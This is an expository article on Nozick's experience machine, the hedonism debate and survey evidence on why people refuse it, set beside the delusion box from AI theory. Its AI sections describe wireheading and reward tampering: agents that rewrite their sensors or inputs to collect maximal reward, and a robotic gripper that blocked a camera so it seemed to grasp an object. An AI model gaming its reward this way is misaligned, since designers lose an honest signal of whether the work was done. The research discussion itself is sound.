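# Nozick's experience machine and the delusion box: do people, and can artificial agents, value the world over their percepts?

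## Nozick's experience machine and the delusion box

The experience machine is an imaginary device that gives its users any experiences they choose while their bodies float in a tank and they believe that everything is real. The American philosopher Robert Nozick described it in *The Experience Machine* (1974) to test the idea that nothing matters to people except how their lives feel. The delusion box, a formal device from the theory of artificial intelligence, lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it. The computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau introduced it in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) to ask which kinds of agent would choose altered inputs over accurate ones. The two devices look alike, and a few researchers have treated the first as a precedent for the second. Whether the experience machine is a precedent depends on why people refuse it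 and on what an artificial agent pursues.

### The machine in 1974 and 1989

Nozick asks the reader to suppose that neuropsychologists could stimulate the brain of a person in a tank so that the person would feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend. People who worry about choosing badly can pick from a large library of experiences, which businesses have compiled by researching other people's lives. Each programme runs for two years, after which users spend ten minutes or ten hours out of the tank choosing the next one. While inside, they don't know they are in a tank. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. Nozick tells readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines, and to treat a little distress beforehand as trivial compared with a lifetime of bliss. Each stipulation removes a reason to refuse that has nothing to do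 with the value of experience itself.

Nozick thinks that readers will refuse anyway, as most survey respondents do, and he gives three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, and often they want the experience of doing something only because they first want to do it. He asks why they want to do it at all, but leaves the question open. Second, people want to be a certain sort of person. He calls someone who has spent years in the tank "an indeterminate blob", because there is no fact about whether they are brave or kind, and so he considers plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine confines its user to a reality that people made, with no contact with anything deeper. He connects this to disputes over psychoactive drugs, which some people regard as small experience machines and others as a route to the deeper reality that the machine excludes.

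Nozick's experience machine targets a family of views about well-being, meaning how good a life is for the person living it. Lorenzo Buscicchi's *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines hedonism about well-being as the thesis that pleasures and pains entirely determine it. Hedonism is a mental state theory, meaning a theory on which only how a life feels from the inside directly affects well-being. A mental state theorist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes a life go better, but only through the feelings it causes, so the victim of a perfect hoax would be just as well off. Another mental state theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person believes they are getting what they want. On any of these views, a good enough programme in the machine is better than an ordinary life, and refusing it looks like a mistake.

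Nozick then imagines further machines, each supplying something the earlier ones lacked. The transformation machine turns its user into whatever sort of person they would like to be, provided they stay the same individual. If good character were the only thing missing from the tank, a person could use this machine to become brave and witty, then plug into the experience machine. Nozick says that surely nobody would, and concludes that something matters besides experiences and what one is like. He doesn't think the trouble is a mismatch between the two either, since the experience machine could restrict each user to experiences possible for a person of their kind. The result machine addresses the wish to make a difference by producing in the world whatever its user would have produced, so that the novel exists and the friend is helped.

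Nozick's argument is thinner for the result machine. He gives a definite verdict on the plain machine and the transformation machine, but he reports mostly unease about the result machine and declines to pursue the details. All these devices disturb him because they live people's lives for them. He suggests that perhaps we desire "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality", which no machine can do for us. He ends the passage by applying the argument to animals. Until someone explains what matters to people besides experience, and shows that the explanation does not also cover animals, nobody can reasonably claim that only animals' felt experiences limit what people may do to them.

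Nozick revised the thought experiment fifteen years later, in *The Examined Life* (1989). The 1974 version also covered a whole life, but the user came out every two years, which some of the people who refused in a later survey said would be depressing. In the 1989 version the user goes in for good. The suppliers are now "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy", and a user who wants uncertainty can have the machine choose at random among alternatives selected beforehand. Nozick also separates the question of value from two others that people tend to confuse with it, one about knowledge (can you know that you are not already plugged in?) and one about metaphysics (don't the machine's experiences make up a real world of their own?). He is asking whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best, on the grounds that only how a life feels matters, so comparing the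 machine with a life of torture would not answer his question.

In the later text, Nozick adds that few parents would want their children to have a life full of satisfactions that rested on deceptions, with friends who snicker behind their backs and a spouse who has secret affairs. He would also object, though less strongly, if everyone floated in the same tank and shared one coordinated illusion. He also makes a stronger claim than in 1974, when he concluded that something besides experience matters *to us* from the fact that we would not use the machine. Now he holds that connection to reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, and that this is why people desire it. Surveys and experiments can provide fairly direct evidence about the earlier claim, but the later one is much harder to study that way.

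### Actions, percepts and rewards

Theorists model an artificial agent as acting in steps, receiving a percept from its environment after each action. The percept is everything the agent receives at that step. The agent's history, which is the sequence of its actions and percepts so far, is all the information it has. In reinforcement learning, the percept includes a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to maximise. The term doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess-playing agent that receives 1 for winning and −1 for losing. This reward is enough to make a moderately intelligent agent try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can modify its sensors to always report the maximum reward, whatever happens on the board.

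Researchers call this wireheading, which means obtaining reward by acting on the reward signal or its channel instead of doing what the designers meant to encourage. The name goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own brains through an electrode. For a learner that simply maximises reward, wireheading is almost by definition the most rational course, according to *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special case of reward hacking, or exploiting any unintended loophole in a reward function. Its example of ordinary reward hacking is a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. The line between wireheading and ordinary reward hacking is not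 very sharp, since the gripper also interferes with the camera view that its reward depends on.

Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts and discards those that its history contradicts. It gives the remaining programs weights that halve with each extra bit of length. Suppose a lamp has blinked on and off a hundred times. "Keep alternating" and "alternate a hundred times, then stay dark" both fit, but the second takes a longer program, so AIXI expects more blinking without ruling out the dark. For each action it could take, AIXI works out how much reward would follow under each remaining program if it went on choosing as well as possible. It then averages these rewards using the programs' weights and takes the action with the highest expected total.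 No real computer could carry this out. AIXI appeals to theorists because it does not fail through poor reasoning, so if it does something perverse, the likely cause is the goal it pursues.

The delusion box lets an agent of this kind manipulate its own percepts. Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which stands for the real world, and a box that everything from the inner environment passes through before it reaches the agent. The box runs a program that the agent writes as part of its action, so at every step the agent both acts on the world and decides how the box will alter what comes back. At first, the program changes nothing. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have these two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become confident that the box exists. It can then have the box deliver whatever it likes, including a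 perfect reward at every step. Ring and Orseau consider four agents, which pursue reward, a goal, correct predictions and knowledge respectively, and argue that only the knowledge-seeker would avoid constant use of the box.

### The proposed parallel

Mental state theories and reward-driven agents rank possibilities in similar ways. On a mental state theory, two lives that feel the same from the inside are equally good for the people who live them, whatever is going on outside. For a reward-driven agent, two futures that bring the same rewards at the same times are equally worth choosing, whatever state the inner environment is in. Such an agent has a percept-based utility function, which depends only on the history of actions and percepts. A world-based utility function instead depends on states of the environment, which the agent has to infer from its percepts. On the theory that puts belief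 in the place of pleasure, a want is satisfied when the person thinks it is. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is roughly similar, since it counts its goal as achieved when its observations look right.

The analogy between the experience machine and the delusion box is imperfect in several ways. A mental state theory is a claim about which lives are good, whereas a utility function describes what an agent will choose, not whether the choice is good for the agent or whether anything could be. An AIXI-like agent's use of the box would therefore be no evidence for or against the claim Nozick made in 1989, and would be relevant to his 1974 claim only as a contrast. The user of the experience machine also forgets the tank, while the agent remembers its whole history, including its instructions to the box, and uses the box anyway.

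An agent with a world-based utility function would have no objection to the result machine, unless its designers had made the function depend on who brings the results about. A person who would refuse even the result machine wants something more than a world in the right state. "Caring about the world" may therefore not be one thing, and the usual contrast between percepts and world leaves out Nozick's first reason for refusing the experience machine, the wish to do things.

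### Who compared agents with people

Ring and Orseau write that the reward-driven agent's use of the box "invites comparison with human drug use", but they add that the agent, unlike the human, keeps its capacity to reason and still receives information from the world, since it only has to overwrite the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their observations and so go blind, which Ring and Orseau think is closer to the human case. This makes it hard to treat the delusion box as an experience machine, because the agent most like a hedonist can still observe the world and is therefore the least like a person in a tank. Their paper has six references, all technical, and none is to Nozick.

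A year later, Bill Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, called the delusion box "in a sense" a formalization of wireheading, and took human motivation as a sign that agents could avoid it. His dogs are out of sight as he writes, and he judges that they are reasonably happy from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen, not from any present perception. If he watches a film that evening, it will delude his observations, but he will recognize what he sees as make-believe. In a short follow-up note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) finds a "precise analogy" between the box and the rat with the electrode, though only for agents that have a reward signal. He adds that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he predicts, using his model of the world, that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, which he values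 now. Neither text cites Nozick, although the dog example would be a decent reply to the offer of an experience machine. Hibbard uses the example as a hint for design, and because it is one man's introspection, it is weak evidence about people in general.

Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, discusses both Nozick's experience machine and the delusion box but does not connect them. He cites Nozick in the introduction, after listing examples of human wireheading that range from heroin to counterfeit money, and presents the experience machine as one of the best efforts to refute ethical hedonism. The delusion box comes up later, in a section on sensory illusions, where he calls people notorious users of such boxes and gives television, books and video games as examples. If Hibbard is right about films, this list is too broad, because a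 viewer who knows that a story is made up still knows what is real. Yampolskiy also warns against equating a machine's pursuit of reward with human pleasure-seeking, since he knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense.

Everitt and Hutter make the link explicit in a footnote, where they write that the difference between reinforcement learning agents and agents with world-based utility "is mirrored in the *experience machine* debate", which they trace to Nozick. They say the first kind would enter the machine and the second would not, which follows almost directly from how they define the two agents. Their machine also makes its user "useless to the 'real world'", a consideration Nozick had tried to remove by letting everybody plug in.

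Heather Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, compares the two devices. She argues that reinforcement learning agents follow the logic of hedonistic act utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that yields the most pleasure, so she finds Ring and Orseau's result unsurprising. This inference seems too quick, because utilitarians add up everyone's pleasure, while the experience machine concerns what is good for one person. As Buscicchi points out, a hedonistic utilitarian might well do more good by staying out of the machine and persuading others to get in.

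*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) extends a model of substance addiction in natural agents to Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues renamed the delusion box problem RF-input tampering, in which the agent corrupts the information that its reward function (RF) uses. They classed the rats and hedonic drugs separately, as tampering with the reward function itself. Under that scheme, the experience machine, which feeds its user false scenes, is closer to the delusion box than the electrode is. But the reward-driven agent that Ring and Orseau described can overwrite its reward directly, which makes it more like the rat, so Hibbard's analogy still holds for that agent at least.

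Ring and Orseau present the delusion box as a step towards realism, arguing that real agents are part of the environment they act on and will probably find ways to control their own inputs. Other people later compared it with Nozick's experience machine, but the similarities don't show that one was derived from the other.

Several different kinds of evidence bear on how far that comparison holds. Philosophers have argued over what refusing the machine would prove, and survey researchers have varied the story to find out why people refuse. Some experimenters have offered people and animals choices with real stakes. For artificial agents, the evidence comes from formal arguments, which hold only for agents that meet their assumptions, and from experiments on trained systems that can alter their own feedback.

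## The argument against hedonism and the hedonist replies

Suppose most people would refuse the experience machine. Their refusal is a fact about what people choose, whereas hedonism is a claim about what makes a life good for the person living it. Anyone who uses the refusal against hedonism must therefore explain how it bears on that claim. Philosophers have tried to do this by deduction and by inference to the best explanation. The deduction fails fairly quickly, and most hedonist replies address the inference to the best explanation.

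### From refusal to value

The deductive version that Buscicchi describes runs roughly as follows:

1. The vast majority of reasonable people value contact with reality as well as pleasure.
2. Therefore, contact with reality is good for people in itself.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

Step 3 follows from step 2, because under hedonism only pleasure is good for people in itself. But step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, which only describes what people value. As Buscicchi points out, most people value wealth too, but someone who doesn't care about wealth isn't necessarily making a mistake. Adding the premise that whatever most people value is good for them would make the argument valid, but the argument would then depend on whether that premise is true.

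Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, looks for a version of that premise that could support the argument. He rejects the idea that well-being consists in getting what you want, because people often get what they most wanted and are no better off. He then considers whether nearly universal desires are a reliable guide to what is good. Wealth seems to be a counterexample, since nearly everyone wants it and some people live well without it, but people want money mainly for what it brings. So Silverstein narrows the premise to things that nearly everybody wants for their own sake, and invents a case to test it. Tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes them enormously addictive, and soon almost everyone craves smoking for itself. The smokers don't enjoy it, they neglect everything else, and they turn down a cure when offered one. On the narrowed premise, smoking would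 be the only good thing in their lives, which is hard to believe.

The cigarette case shows that nearly everyone can desire something for its own sake without its being good for anyone. Such desires may still be evidence of what is good, and Silverstein accepts that any search for the good life has to begin with what people want. The smokers' craving is easy to dismiss because we know where it came from. To dismiss the desire for reality in the same way, Silverstein needs to explain where that desire came from, which he goes on to do.

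Silverstein suspects that the deduction seems plausible because the word "matters" has two meanings. In the weaker sense, if it matters to me whether it rains today, I have hopes that depend on the weather, while in the stronger sense, if philosophy is all that matters in life, a life without philosophy is a poor one. Nozick moves from "we care about other things" to "other things matter" in the weaker sense, and then to "there is more to a good life than happiness", which requires the stronger sense. The argument works only if the word keeps the same meaning throughout.

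Nozick may not have intended the deduction at all. In 1989 he denied that the machine's fault was merely that it fails to give people what they want, since that would make getting what you want the standard of a good life. He thought that people desire connection to reality because it is important, not the other way round. Ben Bramble's review of the debate, also called *The Experience Machine* (2016), therefore reconstructs the objection without mentioning desire:

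1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for a person.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

This argument is valid. On Bramble's reading, Nozick's question about whether you would plug in is meant only to prompt the judgement in premise 1, which he doesn't argue for because he expects readers to agree. Bramble reports that the philosopher Fred Feldman takes the 1974 passage to be about psychology, noting that it never mentions welfare or value. Bramble replies that in 1989 Nozick says explicitly that whether to plug in is a question of value. Feldman could be right about the 1974 book and Bramble about the 1989 one.

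A judgement can be widely shared and still be wrong, so premise 1 needs some support. An inference to the best explanation, which Buscicchi thinks is the most convincing form of the argument, tries to provide it:

1. Most people who consider the machine care about contact with reality for its own sake, and would give up pleasure to keep it.
2. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
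3. Therefore, contact with reality probably is good for people in itself, and hedonism is probably false.

Nozick's 1989 remark amounts to premise 2, although he doesn't say how a thing's importance leads people to desire it. For the inference to work, people must actually refuse the machine for the sake of reality, and no rival explanation can account for their refusal equally well. The refusal must also be more likely if hedonism is false than if it is true. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, credits Feldman and Alex Barber with the point that people who believed hedonism was false would refuse the machine even if hedonism were true, which threatens this last requirement.

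### Other reasons for refusing

People might refuse to plug in for practical reasons. The power might fail, the operators might turn out to be sadists, or religious zealots might storm the building, and a hedonist has as much reason as anyone to fear these things. Silverstein finds this reply weak, although he defends hedonism. He suggests letting people try the machine before committing, and thinks most would still refuse. Bramble proposes asking whether plugging in would be best for someone, perhaps a stranger, if nothing in fact goes wrong, rather than asking what people would choose. He gives the same answer to explanations that appeal to irrational fears or to status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are. But he concedes that a fear or bias could also distort judgements about well-being, so changing the question reduces the problem without removing it.

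Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, argues that intuitions don't always respond to stipulations, so telling readers to ignore a worry may not be enough. She suggests filling in the concrete details that would make the worry irrelevant, after which the machine may seem less bad. Buscicchi has a similar doubt about Nozick's instruction to disregard the brief distress before plugging in. People avoid the dentist even when they know a visit would benefit them, so the prospect of a few horrible minutes could easily affect their answer. A hedonist can explain this part of the refusal, but nobody can tell by reflection alone how large a part it is.

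Rawlette, who wrote the article as Sharon Hewitt, has a more general objection, which Buscicchi summarises. Thought experiments draw out preferences that people have before they reflect. People don't know where these preferences come from, and they may not find out by reflecting. Someone who says "I refused because I want my life to be real" may be sincere but wrong about the reason. This is a good reason for caution, but it is hard to limit it to the experience machine. Most of us also judged that pleasure is good for people before we reflected on it, and hedonists rely heavily on that judgement.

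Other hedonists accept that people refuse to plug in because they would lose something valuable, but deny that this is well-being. People might refuse out of moral disapproval, since a life in the tank helps nobody. Nozick tried to exclude this explanation by letting everyone plug in, and Silverstein agrees that he succeeded. But Silverstein thinks that two other kinds of value are harder to exclude. We may find life in the tank aesthetically unattractive, or we may think it unworthy of a human being because it develops none of the abilities central to human nature. Neither judgement implies that the life is bad for the person in the tank. The philosopher James Griffin had written in 1986 that he prefers reality because it would make his life better for him, not because it would be morally better or more noble. Griffin gives no argument for this, as Silverstein objects, but it isn't obvious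 what an argument could look like, since Griffin is reporting a judgement and Silverstein doubts that anyone can identify their own judgements so precisely.

If Silverstein is right, hedonism about well-being survives, but people have good reasons to refuse the life that would be best for them. Nozick's 1974 claim that something matters to people besides their experiences would still hold, because people who refuse the tank because they think it ugly or unworthy of them care about more than how their lives feel.

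### Where the desire for reality comes from

Silverstein's main reply is an account of how people come to want contact with reality. It draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, who hold that happiness shapes desires by reinforcement. For example, a student takes up philosophy because it is enjoyable, and the enjoyment strengthens the desire until the student wants to do philosophy for its own sake and would carry on for some time after the enjoyment stopped. Silverstein adds the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who pursue only their own pleasure tend not to get much of it. Experience therefore weakens people's direct pursuit of happiness and strengthens their desires for other things, such as friendship and autonomy. In ordinary life deception nearly always ends in suffering, so people learn to want the truth, and eventually want it for its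 own sake.

The experience machine is a rare case in which being deceived brings happiness and no suffering follows. Silverstein concludes that our horror at it shows our intuitions are working as they should, because they developed in a world without such machines, but doesn't show that the machine would be bad for us. He also argues that if all our desires, even the desire to avoid the machine, trace back to happiness, the most plausible explanation is that happiness is the only thing good in itself.

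Buscicchi objects that this reply depends on psychological hedonism, the theory that only pleasure motivates people, and that refusing the machine looks like a counterexample to that theory. The objection doesn't seem to apply to Silverstein's argument, because he says that on Brandt's account people come to want many things besides happiness. He adds that his argument would still hold if happiness were only a large part of the explanation.

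Eden Lin makes a better criticism in *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2015), arguing that the psychological story wouldn't support hedonism even if it were true. If we had our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, we wouldn't infer that reproducing is the only thing good for us, or that our judgement that it is good is more reliable than our other judgements. The cause of a desire is separate from the value of its object, so Silverstein can't use the cause to establish the value. He can still weaken premise 2 of the explanatory argument, because if conditioning explains the desire for reality, there is less need to explain that desire by reality's value.

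Roger Crisp, who argues in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) that hedonism should be taken more seriously, offers an evolutionary explanation instead. As Bramble reports it, early humans who valued honesty and genuineness were harder to deceive and so understood the world better. Those who thought accomplishment mattered in itself became better hunters, and their groups rewarded them with food and status. We are descended from people with these attitudes, so we would have them whether or not honesty and accomplishment were good in themselves.

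Bramble asks both Silverstein and Crisp three questions. The first is how a desire for reality, whatever its origin, leads to the judgement that reality is good for people in general, including strangers. The second is which intuitions about well-being can't be explained in this way, since a theory of well-being has to start from some intuitions. The third is how the explanation applies to people who don't have the desire. Bramble doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake, yet he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best for someone. One philosopher's report is weak evidence, but the second question is a serious one for hedonists, because natural selection presumably also influenced our liking for pleasure.

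Hedonists can also use these accounts more modestly. *Theories of Well-being* suggests that their best reply is to admit that the objection has some force, but insist that it rests on common-sense intuitions that hedonism itself may justify our having. People who believe that truth and friendship are good in themselves probably enjoy life more than people who treat them as means to pleasure, so a hedonist can approve of the belief without thinking it true. This explains how the objection could be convincing even if it is wrong, but it gives no reason to think it is wrong.

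### Whether hedonism recommends the machine

Hedonists could also reject the other premise of Bramble's reconstruction and say that the machine would not be best for its user even if hedonism were true. Feldman has proposed a version of hedonism in which pleasure in something real adds more to a life than an otherwise identical pleasure in something false. Most pleasures in the tank would be of the second kind. But this makes well-being depend on facts that the person may never notice, which hedonists are supposed to deny. Berkovski, in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, argues that the change makes hedonism indistinguishable from anti-hedonism, and Lin also doubts that such views are really hedonist.

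Wendy Donner also defends hedonism. According to Silverstein, she holds that an experience is partly defined by its cause, so really writing a novel and seeming to write one are different experiences even if the writer can't tell them apart. *Theories of Well-being* replies that if the world can change what my experience is without my being able to notice, a hedonist would need a reason to deny that it can also change what my experience is worth.

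Perhaps nobody would survive plugging in, because the machine has to erase the memory of having chosen it. Bramble considers whether this might end one stream of consciousness and start another, in which case the machine would give no pleasure to the person who chose it. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw thinks the machine would have to erase much more than that memory, since an ordinary person who suddenly rivalled Proust would find it odd. Buscicchi attributes the worry about survival to Bramble and answers that Nozick's story implies that the user survives. But Bramble himself rejects the worry, because if someone plugged you in while you were asleep, the machine would have no decision to erase, and being in the tank would still not seem best for you.

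Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that only people who really love you will keep saying and doing just the right things, year after year, to give you the full pleasures of being loved. He thinks actors could not do this, and cites the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero is miserable among skilled performers and drawn to the one person who really cares for him. If a machine can't do it either, people who plugged in would lose their most intense and varied pleasures, so a hedonist should advise against it. Bramble adds that many people would happily enter a shared machine with their friends. He asks why, if contact with reality is what matters, other people should matter so much more than the rest of it.

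One could answer that friendship is good in itself, apart from the value of reality in general. Buscicchi objects that Bramble breaks the rules of the thought experiment, since Nozick says that the machine provides the felt pleasures of loving and being loved. Bramble accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated machine might do so, and that plugging in would then be best. But he claims that we can't clearly imagine how it would work, so our intuitions about it are nearly worthless. To test this, he describes a machine whose workings are easier to grasp. He assumes that the universe is deterministic, and has the machine calculate everything you would have experienced if you had stayed out and feed you exactly those experiences. Bramble thinks that plugging into this machine would be no worse for you than staying out.

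### Two lives with the same experiences

Crisp and Lin put almost the same comparison to the opposite use. In the version that Buscicchi attributes to Crisp, one life is pleasant, freely chosen and full, and includes love, courage, a great novel and important scientific discoveries. The other is identical from the inside, but the person lives it in an experience machine. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out Lin's argument in three lines, about two people with experientially identical lives, one of whom, B, is in a machine and has nobody who cares about him or depends on him:

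1. A has more well-being than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A does not have more well-being than B.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

This version has advantages over Nozick's. Nobody has to decide whether to plug in, so fear of wires and attachment to one's present life are less likely to affect people's judgments. The two lives contain the same pleasures, including those of love, so Bramble's explanation is ruled out too. Lin claims only that the comparison gives us some reason to reject hedonism. He also denies that the argument begs the question. Its premises can't all be true unless hedonism is false, but the premises of any valid argument guarantee its conclusion.

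Shelly Kagan's case of the deceived businessman has the same structure but involves no machine. A man dies happy, believing that his family loved him and that his colleagues and community respected him. In one version he is right, and in the other they were all pretending for their own gain and he never found out. The two lives felt the same, so a hedonist has to say that they were equally good for him, but most people would much rather have the first. Nozick's remark about parents who would not want their children's lives to be based on deceptions they never detect relies on the same reaction.

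Bramble replies that no family could fake love for decades without the man's experience suffering in some way, even if he never became suspicious. He is probably right about actual families, but Kagan stipulates that the experiences are the same, and the objection needs only that. Bramble also responds more directly that two lives with identical experiences don't strike him as clearly unequal. He finds the claim that they are equal more intuitive than the claim that it would be best for somebody to plug in halfway through life, so he thinks the comparison weakens Nozick's objection. He also wonders whether two identical streams of experience would belong to two people.

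Buscicchi reports that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think moral concerns distort the comparison. Real scientific discoveries benefit other people, unlike simulated ones, so we may be admiring the contribution when we think we are judging the person's well-being. This reply is more persuasive about Crisp's novelist and scientist than about the businessman, whose two lives could benefit other people equally. One could also change Crisp's example so that neither life affects anyone else.

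### The freebie objection

The comparison faces another difficulty because choosing reality requires giving up no pleasure. *The freebie problem* (2018) argues that no thought experiment with this structure can show what we value. In Buscicchi's version of the objection, nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true, so there is always some chance that contact with reality is good for people in itself. If the real life contains just as much pleasure, a sensible hedonist would choose it too, since they would lose nothing and might gain something.

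Suppose, for example, that life in the machine and a real life each contain pleasure worth 100 units. You are 95% confident in hedonism and give the other 5% to a view on which contact with reality adds 20 units. The machine life is worth 100 on either view. The real life is worth 100 if hedonism is true and 120 if it isn't, so its expected value is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 120, or 101. The real life is therefore the better choice, even though you think the two are very likely equally good. For someone only 5% confident in hedonism, the real life would have an expected value of 119, and the choice would be the same.

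Nozick's original machine is different because it offers more pleasure than real life. If the machine offers 150 units of pleasure and real life offers 100, refusing it means giving up 50. How much value reality would have to add to make refusing worthwhile depends on how confident you are in hedonism.

| Confidence in hedonism | Expected value of the real life when pleasures are equal (machine life: 100) | Units reality must add to justify refusing a machine worth 150 |
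|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100.2 | more than 5,000 |
| 95% | 101 | more than 1,000 |
| 50% | 110 | more than 100 |
| 5% | 119 | more than about 53 |

Everyone in the table chooses reality when it requires giving up no pleasure. When it does require giving up pleasure, someone who is 95% confident in hedonism should refuse the machine only if reality would be worth at least ten times all the pleasure in an ordinary life. Refusing in this second case is therefore much better evidence that a person rejects hedonism. The calculation assumes that value can be measured in the same units on both views, and that the person sees no chance of reality being bad for them in itself. Both assumptions seem reasonable here.

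Lin could answer that his argument is about which life contains more well-being, not which to choose. Our 95% hedonist should choose the real life but, when asked which life is better, should say "probably neither". The freebie does no harm if people keep these questions separate, but it is doubtful that they do. A forced choice makes this harder, as when Rowland (2017) tested such a case for *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* without letting respondents call the lives equal. *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (2018) finds the freebie problem in Lin's version but not in Nozick's. Making the pleasures equal keeps fear and bias out of the comparison, but it also removes the sacrifice of pleasure that, in Nozick's version, would show that people care about reality.

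### Trade-offs

Restoring the sacrifice makes people's verdicts harder to interpret. Stevenson proposes that people respond to these cases by working out pay-offs and trade-offs for the person in the story, rather than by reporting intuitions about what is valuable. Each version of the story changes the terms, so it isn't surprising that the answers change too. Someone who thought that contact with reality was worth 30 units of pleasure would refuse a machine that raised their pleasure from 100 units to 120, but accept one that raised it to 150. They would hold the same non-hedonist values in both cases.

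If Stevenson is right, both sides have inferred too much from single answers. Accepting the machine doesn't make someone a hedonist, because they may value reality but think that staying in it would mean giving up too much. Buscicchi observes that a person with severe chronic pain might reasonably plug in for this reason. Nozick allowed for this by saying he was not comparing the machine with a life of torture. Someone who refuses may do so because they expect little from the machine. Stevenson also distinguishes between how well a person is doing and how well their life is going. The deceived businessman could be doing well in a life that is going badly, which might be why people hesitate over his case.

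### Trouble for desire theories

Many philosophers who reject hedonism because of the experience machine prefer a desire theory, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what they want, rather than just believing they have it. Hawkins (2016) notes in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that many people assume the machine refutes every theory on which well-being depends only on mental states. Desire theories don't make that claim about well-being, and they seem to explain easily why life in the machine is bad for us. Most people want real friends and real achievements, and the machine provides neither.

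The explanation covers only people who have those desires. If someone wants nothing except pleasant experiences, even after careful thought, a desire theory, like hedonism, implies that plugging in would be best for them. Yet Bramble says that when we meet the rare people who would welcome the machine, we tend to feel that they are making a mistake, and not merely one about their own preferences. Bramble therefore suggests treating Nozick's case as an objection to both theories, since if the judgement that the tank is a bad place to live counts against hedonism, it should count against desire theories too.

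The same difficulty would arise if the machine's suppliers first operated on their customers to remove every desire for anything outside the tank. The customers would then get everything they wanted, but this would reassure few people who were worried about the tank. Silverstein's smokers are in much the same position, although theirs is less pleasant.

A desire theorist can accept the conclusion and say that if somebody truly wants only experiences, nobody else can rightly call the machine bad for them. This seems more defensible than the hedonist's reply, which is that even unwilling people would be better off inside. Bramble's judgement about willing users may also be less widely shared than the judgement that most of us should stay out. But the desire theorist's reply isn't available to anyone who agrees with Nozick that connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it.

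Crisp suspects that the argument over hedonism should not be about reality. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, he imagines a machine that connects its users to a single virtual world, where they make real choices and form real friendships with one another. Climbing Kilimanjaro there takes the same planning and skill, and poses the same challenges, as climbing the physical mountain. If such a life lacks nothing important, then the important things missing from Nozick's tank were friendship, achievement and understanding, and critics did not need a machine to object that hedonism leaves these out. Nozick thought that life in an illusion would lack something important even if everyone shared the illusion, but his users all floated in one tank, whereas Crisp's can act.

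Several of these disputes depend on facts about people that can't be established by argument. Silverstein's account of conditioning is a psychological claim, and so is the claim that people refuse the machine out of fear or moral disapproval. Even knowing all such facts would not settle whether Nozick was right in 1989, because two philosophers might agree completely about what people want and why, and still disagree about whether a willing user of the machine is missing anything.

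## Survey experiments on why people refuse the machine

Survey researchers have tested some of the hedonists' explanations of why people refuse the machine by varying the story. Depending on the version, between 10% and 87% of respondents have chosen the machine. Their answers depend heavily on whether they start inside the machine or outside it and whether they choose for themselves or for a stranger, which shouldn't matter much if people refuse because they value reality.

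### Starting inside the machine

According to Buscicchi, Adam Kolber reversed Nozick's question in 1994 by asking readers whether they would get off an experience machine they were already on. As in Nozick's version, choosing reality means giving up a lot of pleasure, but here the machine is the life the person knows. Someone who refuses Nozick's machine because reality is important should want to leave Kolber's, so a person who would stay put in both cases seems to be attached to whatever they already have.

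Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a general form of this check in 2006 and called it the reversal test. Weijers (2013) explains in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that the tester rewrites a scenario so that the feature people objected to is already part of the present situation instead of a proposed change. If the objection disappears, people were probably objecting to the change, which would be a sign of status quo bias. But the test can't establish that the preference for keeping things as they are is inappropriate, because changing one's life can have real drawbacks.

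Psychologists have good evidence of status quo bias in decisions much smaller than giving up a whole life. In experiments that Weijers describes, students who filled out a survey were given either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and could then easily swap it for the other. By chance, about half should have got the one they liked less, but only about 10% swapped. Another study compared electricity customers who had reliable but expensive service with customers who had cheaper, less reliable service. Both groups saw six combinations of price and reliability, including one labelled as their current service. In each group about 60% preferred the one with that label, and only 6% wanted what the other group had. Piara, Lam and Feldman later repeated four decision problems from the 1988 article that first demonstrated the bias experimentally. In two preregistered experiments, each with more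 than 300 American participants, they found strong support for the bias in three of the four problems.

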